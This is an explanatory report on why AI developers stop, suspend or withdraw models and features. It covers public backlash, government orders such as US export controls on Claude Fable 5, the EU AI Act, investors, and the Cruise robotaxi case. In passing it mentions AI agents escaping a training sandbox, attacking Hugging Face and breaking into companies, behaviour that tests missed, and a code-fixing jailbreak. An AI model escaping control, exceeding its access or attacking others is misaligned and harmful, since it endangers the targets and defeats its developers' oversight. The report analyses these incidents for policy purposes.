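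The first attempt to retire GPT-4o failed because its successor did not give these users what they wanted. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said the users had asked for more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

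The 0.1% figure may understate the model's importance to people who could use it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so if the figure is a share of all users, the share among subscribers was higher. Still, the second retirement lasted, which suggests that a developer can withdraw a popular model more easily if it first replaces what people valued in it.

GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence that developers withdraw models because they are dangerous. OpenAI's announcement cited better successors and low use, and did not present the retirement as a safety measure. The company also kept GPT-4o available through the API. On 11 March, less than a month after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI was replacing individual models while continuing its practice of releasing them to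 the public.

Replacement reduces a risk only if the substitute is safer, as the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying CFCs were. A newer AI model may be better behaved, but it is usually also more capable and could do more damage if its safeguards failed. Replacing only the risky part of a practice is more promising. In OpenAI's search training, for example, a stored copy of the web can largely replace live internet access. The developer must also block access to the real internet, which OpenAI had not fully done before the September escape.

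## Do public anger and government orders make developers stop?

Public anger and government orders can make a developer stop even when it thinks its product is safe enough. Public anger has stopped several AI practices within days, though usually only for one feature or one group of users. Government orders have had a wider effect, and one cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 in a single evening. Developers later brought back much of what they had stopped, often with new limits.

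| Case | Main pressure | What stopped | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | Anger and ridicule online | Images of people | The feature, after six months, with limits |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, June 2020 | Protests against police violence | IBM's general face software; the others' sales to police | IBM later took on government face-matching work |
| Facebook, November 2021 | Privacy lawsuits and public concern | Recognising people in photos | Face matching against scams, from 2024 |
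| Character.AI, November 2025 | Lawsuits over deaths, and the threat of new laws | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Guided stories in its place |
| Grok, January 2026 | Public anger, then regulators in several countries | Editing photos of real people into revealing clothes | Access in the countries that had blocked Grok |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Order from the privacy regulator | The whole service in Italy | The service, after four weeks |
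| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US export controls | All access | The model, after 19 days, with a new filter |

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures it had made of German soldiers of 1943 as Black or Asian. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February, although no regulator had told it to.

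Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within weeks, but Google only began restoring it at the end of August. At first, only paying subscribers could use it, and it would not make realistic images of identifiable people or any images of children.

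The pictures were embarrassing but not very dangerous, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't explain why Google acted so quickly. The feature was new and Gemini worked without it, so Google could suspend it with little disruption. Anyone could also type a request to check whether Google had fixed the problem, so restoring the feature too early would have led to more ridicule.

### Facial recognition

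Criticism of facial recognition grew for years before companies stopped selling it to the police. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Civil liberties groups and some of Amazon's own employees objected to police use, but Amazon kept selling its software.

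A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

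Facial recognition had played no part in Floyd's death, but the protests made working closely with the police look bad, and the companies had little to lose by dropping this business. Microsoft said it had no police customers for facial recognition. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, so the moratoria changed who sold the software more than whether the police used it.

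The promises still proved fairly durable. In 2021, Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice. IBM's promise was narrower, covering only "general purpose" products, and in 2023 the company won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that includes face matching.

In November 2021 Meta announced that Facebook would stop recognising people in photos and would delete the face templates of more than a billion users. By then it had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. But Meta kept the underlying technology and said it still saw uses for it. In October 2024 it began testing face matching for two purposes that were easier to defend, catching advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and helping people recover hacked accounts.

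### Character.AI and Grok

Lawsuits let a company estimate what public anger could cost it. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI first responded with safeguards, including a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. That September, more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.

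On 29 October 2025, a day after two senators proposed banning chatbots like its own for minors, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and afterwards it offered them guided stories instead. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it kept most of its business. Many pressures arrived together, so it is hard to say which one led to the decision. The first lawsuit was not enough by itself, since the company continued to allow minors open-ended chat for another year.

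The order of events is clearer with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

The complaints alone had little effect. On 9 January, X limited the image tools on its network to paying subscribers, which mainly reduced the number of people who could misuse them. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general also announced an investigation, and X said that Grok would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers. X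 probably made this change because of the regulators, who might not have acted so quickly without the public outcry.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Reuters reporters tested it soon afterwards and found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even when the reporters said those people had not consented. Public attention had fallen by then, and the limits were less complete than X's announcement had suggested.

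### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A regulator can stop a practice before public anger builds. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT had also recently exposed some users' payment details and chat titles. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

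On 12 April the Garante published its requirements for OpenAI. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used for training, and ask users to confirm their age. Most of this was due by the end of the month, and stricter age checks could follow later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI could restore the service so soon because the requirements were public and specific, and none of them required it to retrain the model.

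A government order works best on a company that wants to stay in the country. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the service in other ways.

### Who stopped Fable 5, and why

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, issued the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

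The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access, including its own foreign employees, so it covered internal deployment as well as customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown, which Anthropic chose because it could not check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the case, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey the same order and keep serving Americans.

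The reasons are less well documented than the order itself. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the national security concern. The government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to show the model some code and ask it to fix any faults.

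According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, however, a White House official said the government had taken Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and the export controls followed soon after. This account relies on unnamed officials with an interest in justifying the order, but it is consistent with Anthropic's public position that the model should have stayed available.

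If the account is accurate, this case is unusually clear evidence that government orders make developers stop. The developer had heard the government's concern, disagreed with it, and kept the model running until it received a legal order. OpenAI's August slowdown is harder to attribute to a single cause because several favored slowing down.

It is debatable whether the order was justified. Anthropic later tested the one exploit in Amazon's report on eight other models, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. It argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That argument is strong if the danger is limited to what the jailbreak had already revealed. The government could answer that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a small gap in its safeguards is more worrying than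 the same gap in a weaker model. When Anthropic objected, it had found no evidence that this gap allowed anything more dangerous, but it had only had the report for a short time.

The order also went through little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the June order, but outsiders could not rule out a connection without published evidence. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed at the time that the United States was now able and willing to stop a frontier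 model, but had not settled who should decide or what evidence should be enough.

### How Fable 5 came back

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Export law had in effect become a licensing system for one company's models, although no law set out what a model needed for approval. In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI knew the Garante's conditions more than two weeks before it returned.

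The new classifier that blocks Amazon's method also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's researchers disagreed with another part of the department, which had found the safeguards inadequate.

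Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on added ability. It might score higher on how easily someone can turn it into an attack, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. A shared scale could therefore reduce such disputes without ending them. Anthropic promises to begin protective measures immediately for the worst jailbreaks, but it does not promise to suspend the model.

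The order also affected other developers. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at first. OpenAI complied but warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had lost access to its best models only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might lead to an order.

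### Who can order a stop now

Export controls remain the quickest way for the US government to stop a model, but they are poorly suited to this because they only restrict foreign access. A developer could in principle obey them and keep running a dangerous model for American users or with American staff.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

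Those powers depend on a model being on the European market. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before that point, so the Commission would have struggled to stop the OpenAI training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe and still sell it elsewhere, much as OpenAI switched off ChatGPT only in Italy.

American states have mostly chosen to require transparency. California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. California's law makes developers of the largest models publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so a fine of that size would matter mostly for the bad publicity. New York's legislature originally voted to bar the release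 of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought its law closer to California's.

States can do more under ordinary law. In January 2026, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing sexual images of people without their consent, under existing laws rather than an AI safety statute. States can also suspend a company's permit, as California did with the driverless-taxi company Cruise in 2023, but developers don't need a permit to train or release a language model.

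The federal government has tried to keep the states from going further. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, and in July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

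Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. A frontier AI bill in Utah would have required safety plans and incident reports, and it passed a House committee with no votes against. In February the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would not have given the state power to halt a model, and a state that sought that power could expect at least as much resistance.

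### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic objected to how the government stopped Fable 5, but it had already argued that the government should be able to stop models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. His proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, but not for any other reason, to prevent political favouritism.

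The government would probably have found it hard to block Fable 5 under the June proposal. It would have needed an outside assessment that the risk was unacceptable, and Anthropic reports that CAISI considered the safeguards strong. The proposal would not have applied to OpenAI's research models, because it covered deployment and OpenAI did not plan to release them.

Amodei's November proposal closes that gap by covering training and internal use. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile column. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. It could stop any model that passed a threshold without those safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps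 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

Congress has considered similar powers. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly supports, he also says that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

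Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Almost none of the incidents of 2026 would have met that standard, because the agents broke into real companies but came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his priorities. Outsiders can check that promise once there is a bill for Anthropic to support or oppose.

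An agency with the power to block releases also needs a rule for uncertain cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve everything. If developers had to wait for a decision instead, the same staff shortage would delay every model, including safe ones. Amodei's November proposal would at least require a developer past a threshold to show improved safeguards before continuing, which puts more of the burden of proof on the company.

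Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think that judging models one by one is bound to fail. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could help companies justify continuing. This is a serious objection, because OpenAI's tests missed the behaviour of its long-running model, and a government agency would start out knowing less about the model than its developer does. But the objection applies mainly to an agency that approves whatever it can't prove dangerous. An agency that refused approval in such cases would stop developers more often, perhaps so often that Congress would take away its power to do so.

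In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI surpassing human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Regulators would not have to judge each model and would lose much of their discretion, though somebody would still have to decide when a system had passed the limit.

### Broad worry and named victims

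Between 2021 and 2025, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% to 50%, according to the Pew Research Center. Developers kept releasing new models throughout that period. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at that month's midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

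The wording of that result helps explain why public worry rarely makes developers stop a practice. A voter who is angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills gives the same answer as one who fears that AI will escape human control. Others are worried about their jobs, and Amodei suspects that much of the hostility to data centres comes from such economic fears. No single suspension would satisfy all these people. A developer can't tell from the poll which practice to end, and can expect most of its customers to keep using its products whatever they told the pollster.

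When a practice visibly harms a particular person, people can demand something more specific. Everyone who read about Sewell Setzer's death could name the practice at fault, and his mother could sue over it. The women whose photos Grok altered could show a regulator exactly what had happened, and reporters could later test whether Grok still did it. The company then knew what it had to stop, which was usually a small part of its business, and it lost more the longer it refused. Gemini's pictures had no individual victim, but they were just as easy to show and to check.

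Public anger over a named victim doesn't always make a developer stop. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself, sued OpenAI. The company added parental controls and began working on a way to estimate users' ages, but teenagers could still use the chatbot. ChatGPT consists entirely of open-ended conversation, and OpenAI had more to lose than Character.AI did by closing it to a large group of users. Users also get angry when a company takes something away, as OpenAI had learned a few weeks earlier when it withdrew GPT-4o. People remember the harms that led to a stop better than the complaints that companies ignored, so a list of famous cases makes anger look more effective than it is.

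The most dangerous practices are also the least likely to provoke this kind of public anger. OpenAI's agents attacked a company, Hugging Face, and the public learned of OpenAI's role only after the attack was over. Training runs have no users who might notice a problem and post about it. Public pressure therefore works best on released products, but many of the 2026 incidents began in training and testing.

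Voters can still influence those practices through legislation. Such legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says this makes a safety law more likely. But Trump could veto it, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

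## Does losing investors make developers stop?

Losing an investor can end an AI project for good, but it is a poor explanation for most suspensions. The clearest case is Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). A regulator took its cars off California's roads in October 2023, and GM stopped funding the taxis 14 months later, mainly because the business cost too much. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Investors in a company growing that fast usually want it to release its next product sooner.

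### How investors could force a stop

An investor's most direct power is to stop supplying money, which works on a company that spends more than it earns and has little in reserve. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's prospectus. In November, its first sale of shares to the public and a private share sale raised roughly $107 billion more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Investors who lost confidence in December could not have quickly left the company short of money.

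Anthropic's costs also make stopping unattractive to its shareholders. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and owes the money whatever happens to its business. Pausing a training run therefore saves little, and it could greatly reduce sales, because more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

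A fall in the share price makes later fundraising more expensive and reduces the value of employees' stock pay, though it takes no money out of the company. It also reduces the wealth of executives who own shares and decide whether to suspend a practice. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, so a $1 rise in the share price adds about $245 million to the value of his holding. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens this incentive. An executive who fears a fall in the price might stop a risky practice to avoid an accident, or continue it to avoid delaying a product.

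Large customers can also push a developer toward either caution or release. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 without being tied to long-term contracts. Either could threaten to leave over safety, but it could just as easily leave for a better model. In September, a week after Amodei called for a slower pace, three unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the success of OpenAI's Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Opus 5.5 came out three days after that report. Anthropic was under pressure to release because it was about to sell shares to the public and its growth was slowing.

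Insurers may be better placed than investors to influence developers, since they can make safeguards a condition of cover, but they give up that influence if they decline a risk to avoid the loss. California partly relies on insurance for driverless cars, requiring a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests them. No American law makes insurance a condition of training or releasing an AI model. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large legal claims because insurers were reluctant to cover them in full.

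Disclosure duties work more slowly. A company listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This makes hiding an accident more expensive, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop, and having warned investors of a danger puts the company in a better legal position if it carries on. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could threaten human existence, and still sold its shares above the price range it first proposed.

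OpenAI has postponed its own IPO. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company filed confidentially in June, but that Altman later signalled it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. Yeni Şafak reports a more commercial reason, that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first. On either account, OpenAI chose the timing itself, and public investors did not decide what it could train.

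### How Cruise's taxis stopped

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. She was seriously injured.

Cruise told reporters about the human driver and the braking, but left out the dragging. When its staff met regulators the next day, they tried to show a video of the whole event, but had trouble with the internet connection and did not describe the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Cruise also omitted the dragging from a written report to the federal road safety agency, and in 2024 admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

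Cruise kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the collision, although its staff knew what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, after it had learned of the dragging and obtained the full video. The department's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
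|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's vehicle department | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise | Paused its driverless cars in every other state |
| Mid-November 2023 | Cruise | Took cars with human drivers off public roads too |
| Spring 2024 | Cruise | Began driving again, with people at the wheel |
| June 2024 | GM | Put in another $850 million |
| 10 December 2024 | GM | Ended its funding of robotaxis |

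No regulator ordered the nationwide pause. Cruise said it needed to rebuild public trust, and it would have struggled to explain why a car too dangerous for San Francisco was safe enough for Phoenix. But Cruise did not pause nationwide after the collision. It did so two days after California's order. The regulator therefore directly caused the first stop and probably caused the wider one. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned on 19 November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

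GM's behaviour in the following year suggests that the cars were not pulled off the road by a frightened investor. It cut Cruise's 2024 budget by about $1 billion, but it also paid for the company to retrain its staff, improve its software and return to the streets. GM still had high hopes for the business, from which it had once expected $50 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

When GM gave up on Cruise's driverless taxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion since buying Cruise in 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year by stopping. By then GM owned about 90% of the company, so no other shareholder could keep the taxis running. GM moved Cruise's technology into driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, and the taxis never returned to service. In this report's terms, the regulator's order led to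 a suspension and the investor's decision was a withdrawal.

The collision still contributed to the withdrawal. It set Cruise back more than a year, during which Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, grew to over 150,000 paid rides a week. GM might have been more patient if Cruise had kept its permits and its place in the market. However, an owner can tire of a business that loses money for years whether or not it has hurt anyone. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless-car company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable accident.

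This means investors can't be relied on to stop dangerous AI. They are most likely to withdraw when profits look distant, so they could abandon a harmless project or keep funding a dangerous one. Cruise had hardly any revenue when its owner gave up on it. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a shareholder would need a much stronger reason to want its models switched off.

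### A safety delay as a risk to investors

Anthropic disclosed the delay to its next model's pretraining in the "risk factors" section of its prospectus, where companies list the risks of buying their shares. In the same section, it warned that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches points out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company described frontier training runs as taking weeks or months and costing many millions of dollars.

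Anthropic also warned investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A far-sighted shareholder could therefore support a delay to avoid a larger loss. But the delay costs money now, while the loss may never happen or may happen after the shareholder has sold.

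Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings. The pretraining delay differed from warnings about what might happen because it had already begun. Investors who read the filing knew before trading started that Anthropic would sometimes put security ahead of speed.

Investors had less reason to expect a long stop. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up to reduce it. In his view, the central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November slows that plan only slightly. A wait of several months would be harder to reconcile with the plan shareholders invested in.

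### What shares do when a company stops

Economists have studied a similar problem with product recalls, in which a company takes back something it has sold because it may be dangerous. Their usual method is the event study. It estimates how a share normally moves with the market, and treats the rest of the movement around an announcement as the announcement's effect:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

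R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the market's. The researcher estimates α and β from the share's earlier returns, often over 100 trading days or more. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2, and the share falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%. The expected fall is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%.

Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method on American drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). They found that shareholders lost far more than the cost of destroying or repairing the recalled products. A typical drug recall took several per cent off a company's value, and a car recall took less. Competitors' shares fell too. If these findings are right, investors punish a company for the damage to its reputation, and its board has good reason to avoid selling anything it might have to recall.

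Other economists soon disputed the result for cars. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reexamined the same recalls, correcting what they considered errors in how the earlier study had selected and dated them. They found little evidence of significant losses to the carmaker or its competitors. The dates matter because share prices move when investors first learn of a problem, which may be days before the official notice. A year later Philip Bromiley and Alfred Marcus argued that the market's reaction to car recalls was too inconsistent to deter careless behaviour.

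Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) found that companies that recalled consumer products proactively suffered larger falls in share price than companies that were slower and more passive. The researchers suggested that investors took early action as a sign of serious trouble. By the same logic, a developer that suspends a model before anyone is hurt might alarm its shareholders more than one that waits to be ordered to.

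In all these studies, the share price reacts to a stop that the company has already announced. Alphabet's shares likewise fell by more than 4% in February 2024, four days after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Fear of such a fall could influence a later decision, but it could lead a company either to fix its product sooner or to hide the problem for longer.

### The 15.9% rise

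Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day its delay made headlines. They gained $14.57, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Amodei had called the delays "costly" in his essay that day, Scripps News reports. Investors may have admired his caution or thought the cost was trivial, but the price rise alone doesn't establish either.

Another explanation is that many funds had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that copy an index must hold the shares in it. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* reports an estimate by the bank Berenberg that such funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, across all the main indexes.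 Tech Trenches notes that the shares were up only about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the rise came as the close approached. That timing is consistent with index buying but doesn't prove it.

Index buying may not account for all of it either. MSCI had announced the addition 11 days earlier, so traders had time to buy in advance. SpaceX's shares also fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

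The shares were also swinging widely for other reasons. They fell below their issue price of $83 on 24 November, during a general sell-off in technology shares (Zoller, 2026, *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*). Zoller's figures for early Friday, 27 November, imply that they had last closed at about $82.80, and Associated Press figures imply that they closed that Friday at $91.88. They therefore gained about 11% on the trading day before the essay appeared.

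An event study can't separate these causes. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before 30 November, far too few to estimate how they normally move. The pretraining delay had also been public since 26 October, before the shares began trading, so only the other parts of the announcement, such as the pause in releases and the 14-day wait, were new to investors.

The size of the rise is another reason for caution. A price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, so a gain of $14.57 added about $260 billion. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is about $7.8 billion. Even if investors had expected Anthropic to lose all of that, the effect would have been too small to see in the day's movement. Tech Trenches concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that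 the announcement didn't set off a visible wave of selling.

### Who can outvote the founders

Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to stop don't have the votes to replace its directors. The public buys Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to vote that share. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

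GM could end Cruise's taxi service because it owned nearly all of the company and funded it, whereas Anthropic's public shareholders can do little except sell their shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes the purpose of this arrangement as insulating the company's leaders from market forces. It protects them from investors who think they should stop as much as from those who dislike a delay.

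Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This legally allows directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify when they should. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company that Claude had hacked couldn't sue to enforce this duty unless it owned enough Anthropic shares.

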